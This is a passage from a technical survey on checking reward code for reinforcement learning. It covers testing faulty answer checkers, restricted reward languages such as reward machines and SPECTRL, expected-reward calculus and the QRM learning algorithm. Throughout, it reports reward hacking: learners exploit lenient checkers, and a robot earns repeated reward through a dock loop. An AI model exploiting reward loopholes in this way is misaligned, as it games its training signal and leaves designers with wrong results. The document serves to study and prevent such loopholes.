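Most reward code terminates, but that isn't enough to make it checkable, since `total_reward` always terminates too. The length of the run also has to be limited. With a limit of 200 steps, a checker can find out which branch applies by running P for 200 steps. Melo and colleagues point out that if a program always halts and its input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs, though they acknowledge that this is usually impractical. A robot with four possible moves can make 4²⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹²⁰ different sequences of 200 moves. The combined graph avoids listing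 them because it merges all histories that lead to the same vertex. With arbitrary code, a checker has no general way to tell which histories it can merge.

Testing can find many mistakes in a reward program but cannot prove that none remain. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested reward code for language models by generating wrong answers designed to fool it. Deliberately faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The faulty mathematics checker accepted the first number anywhere in the response. Requiring a marked final answer reduced its error rate to 23%, and a stricter comparison of numbers reduced it to zero, though Ray notes that this zero applies only to the generated cases.

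These mistakes were easy to exploit. A search given only the rewards exploited the faulty mathematics checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100.

Testing a reward by itself also doesn't show which flaws an agent will find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied rewards supplied by language models acting as judges. It measured how often the judge accepted each flaw and how often the model produced it before training. In four runs with one flaw blocked, using both measurements correctly predicted which flaw came to dominate in three runs, while using the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted it in none. The advantage of using both was smaller across 24 other runs.

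The delivery reward shows how random tests can miss a loop. If random driving delivers a parcel once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 test runs will probably never reach the dock with a parcel, let alone leave and return. Checking every sequence of up to five actions would find the loop, because the agent receives the second reward on the fifth step. But it would miss a fault that appears only after 100 arrivals. The solver that checked GPT-5's behavior trees had the same limitation.

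### Opaque tests inside restricted languages

SPECTRL avoids some of these problems. Jothimurugan and colleagues show that its task monitors have no cycles except for transitions from a state to itself, so an agent can't earn credit for the same stage twice by going back to it. This holds whatever the predicates test.

Other checks depend on how the predicates are defined, and SPECTRL lets the user define a basic predicate as an arbitrary function of the state. Suppose the predicates for "at the shelf" and "at the dock" are both true at a spot halfway between the two. The robot can then complete "achieve at_shelf; achieve at_dock" by waiting there. If each predicate tests whether the robot is inside a rectangle, a program can detect the overlap by comparing the rectangles' edges. If the predicates are neural networks or calls to a simulator, the compiler has only their names to compare, so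 it can't detect the overlap. It also can't determine in general whether such a predicate can ever be true, or whether two with different names are equivalent.

The monitor's registers also make checking harder. They store real numbers, so the extended state has infinitely many values and a program cannot list them all. Some facts are still easy to prove. In the delivery task, the final reward is the smallest of three margins, so it can never exceed any of them. But the margins the robot can reach depend on the user's functions and the environment. CLAPS can prove success rates for SPECTRL tasks only because it also has a mathematical model of the environment.

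Reward machines can be just as opaque. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' general definition, each transition returns a reward function, which can be any function of the state, action and next state. They call a machine "simple" if every transition returns a constant instead. A one-state machine can express any Markovian reward, so a designer could wrap an existing Python reward in one without making it any easier to analyze.

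### Constraints and expected rewards

Some checks work without fixing every number in a reward. Zhou and Li ruled out their key-dropping loop with an inequality between two holes. A graph search could produce such inequalities automatically. If the delivery reward pays ?₁ when the parcel arrives and ?₂ when it leaves, the loop through the dock gives

?₁ + ?₂ − 2 ≤ 0

The total reward of any loop is a sum of known numbers and holes (the values left to be filled in), so a constraint on that total is linear and a standard solver can handle it. However, finding the loops requires knowing which events can follow one another, and a large graph can have too many loops to list.

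*Highly Incremental* (Schröer and Katoen, 2026) presents a language that keeps ordinary loops and conditionals but makes rewards explicit through the statement `reward a`, which adds the nonnegative amount a to the total. A set of rules called the weakest pre-expectation calculus derives the expected total by working backward through the program.

Suppose the delivery robot has just reached the dock with its parcel. With probability p, it puts the parcel down and the run ends. Otherwise it drives out and comes back:

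```
done := false;
while (not done) {
    reward 10;
    {done := true} [p] {skip}
}
```

The last line in the loop sets `done` to true with probability p and does nothing otherwise. Let Y be the expected reward at the top of the loop while `done` is false. The rule for a random choice averages what follows each branch, which gives p × 0 + (1 − p) × Y. The rule for a reward statement adds its amount, so

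Y = 10 + (1 − p)Y

and Y = 10/p. If the robot puts the parcel down half the time, it earns 20 on average. At p = 0.1 it earns 100, and at p = 0 the equation has no finite solution and the calculus gives infinity. The formula exposes the loophole without any training, since the robot earns more the less often it finishes.

Now suppose the program gives a reward only for the first arrival. Let Z be the expected reward after that first reward. Then Z = (1 − p)Z, and the solution used in the calculus is the smallest nonnegative one, 0. The expected total is 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10 for every p.

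It matters for this analysis that the program gives each reward as it arises. If the program instead counted arrivals in a variable and rewarded them after the loop, a robot that never finished would appear to receive no reward. Schröer and Katoen show that such counters give wrong results when a program may run forever.

They also show how to analyze more than the average total. To find the expected value of f(total) for an increasing function f, they replace each `reward a` with a reward of f(τ + a) − f(τ), where τ is the total so far. The intermediate terms cancel, as in reward shaping, so these differences add up to f of the final total. For example, if f is 1 when the total is at least 30 and 0 otherwise, the expected value is the probability of at least three arrivals, which is 25% when p is one half.

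Loops are still the hard part to verify. To prove an upper bound automatically, the user has to supply a guess called an invariant, and the verifier checks that one pass through the loop does not exceed it. With p = 0.5, a guess of 20 works because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, but a guess of 15 fails because 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 17.5, which is more than 15. By Rice's theorem, no method can find a suitable invariant for every program. Gürtler and Kaminski also rely on invariants for the loops in pBLIMP.

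The method doesn't allow negative rewards, so the example leaves out the penalty for each action. The program also has to describe the agent's behavior, here through the single number p, whereas a designer wants to know about every policy the agent might learn. Reward statements work in programs that leave choices open, but Schröer and Katoen leave the transformation with f for such programs to future work.

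### What the learner loses

Opaque reward code also withholds information from the learning algorithm. QRM, the algorithm that Toro Icarte and colleagues developed for reward machines, keeps a separate table of Q-values for each machine state. After the agent moves from s to s′ by taking action a, QRM calculates for every machine state u what reward r the move would have earned and which state u′ would have come next. It then moves each estimate toward a target:

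Q_u(s, a) → r + γ max Q_u′(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′.

Suppose the delivery robot drives into the dock while its machine is in the state "looking". The move earns nothing, but according to the machine it would have earned 10 in the state "carrying", so QRM also updates the "carrying" table. The robot can therefore learn how to finish a delivery before it has found a shelf. If random driving reaches the dock in one run out of 100, this update happens 100 times as often as a full delivery by chance.

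This reuse of experience works only if the stage of the task does not affect how the environment behaves. If a robot brakes more slowly when loaded, experience gathered without a parcel is wrong for the stage where it carries one. The reuse also fails if the environment's state already records whether the gripper is full, because the state "gripper empty" never occurs in the "carrying" stage.

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared QRM with ordinary Q-learning and two hierarchical methods on four tasks in a small office and ten in the Minecraft-like crafting game. All the methods received the machine's current state, so the comparison with Q-learning measures the benefit of reusing experience rather than of having memory. In the office, QRM quickly learned the best policies, while the hierarchical methods settled on worse ones and Q-learning had not found the best policies when training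 ended. A version of QRM with neural networks also outperformed the alternatives in a world of moving balls, though only the tabular version is guaranteed to eventually find an optimal policy. QRM failed on DIRL's 16-room map, which showed that reusing experience was not enough for long tasks.

A learner with access to reward code could try something similar by running the code on altered histories, but it would have to guess which histories to try. A reward machine provides a short list of states that covers every case.

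### Why general-purpose code remains common

Many rewards can't be written as a finite-state machine. Checking a program written by a language model means running tests on it, and checking a mathematical answer may require algebra software. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) attributes the recent progress of reasoning models to rewards like these, in which a program checks each answer. When the agent gives one answer and gets one reward, it has no loop to exploit and no stages to share experience between. The main risk is then that the checker accepts a wrong answer.

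The same paper shows that a restricted language can help even here. Its tasks use authorization policies, which determine whether an agent may use a tool. The policies are readable functions over fixed categories, so the researchers could calculate the exact reward and compare it with more lenient checkers. In every replication run, training with one of these lenient checkers led to a lower true reward than training with the exact one. The researchers acknowledge that they gave up some generality to get this exactness.

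For tasks with several stages, a designer can combine the two approaches by putting the stages in a reward machine with constant rewards and writing the event detectors in Python. In the delivery example, a graph search could then prove that the machine gives the reward only once, however the detectors behave. It could not prove that a parcel was actually delivered, so the designer would still have to test the code that detects a parcel at the dock.
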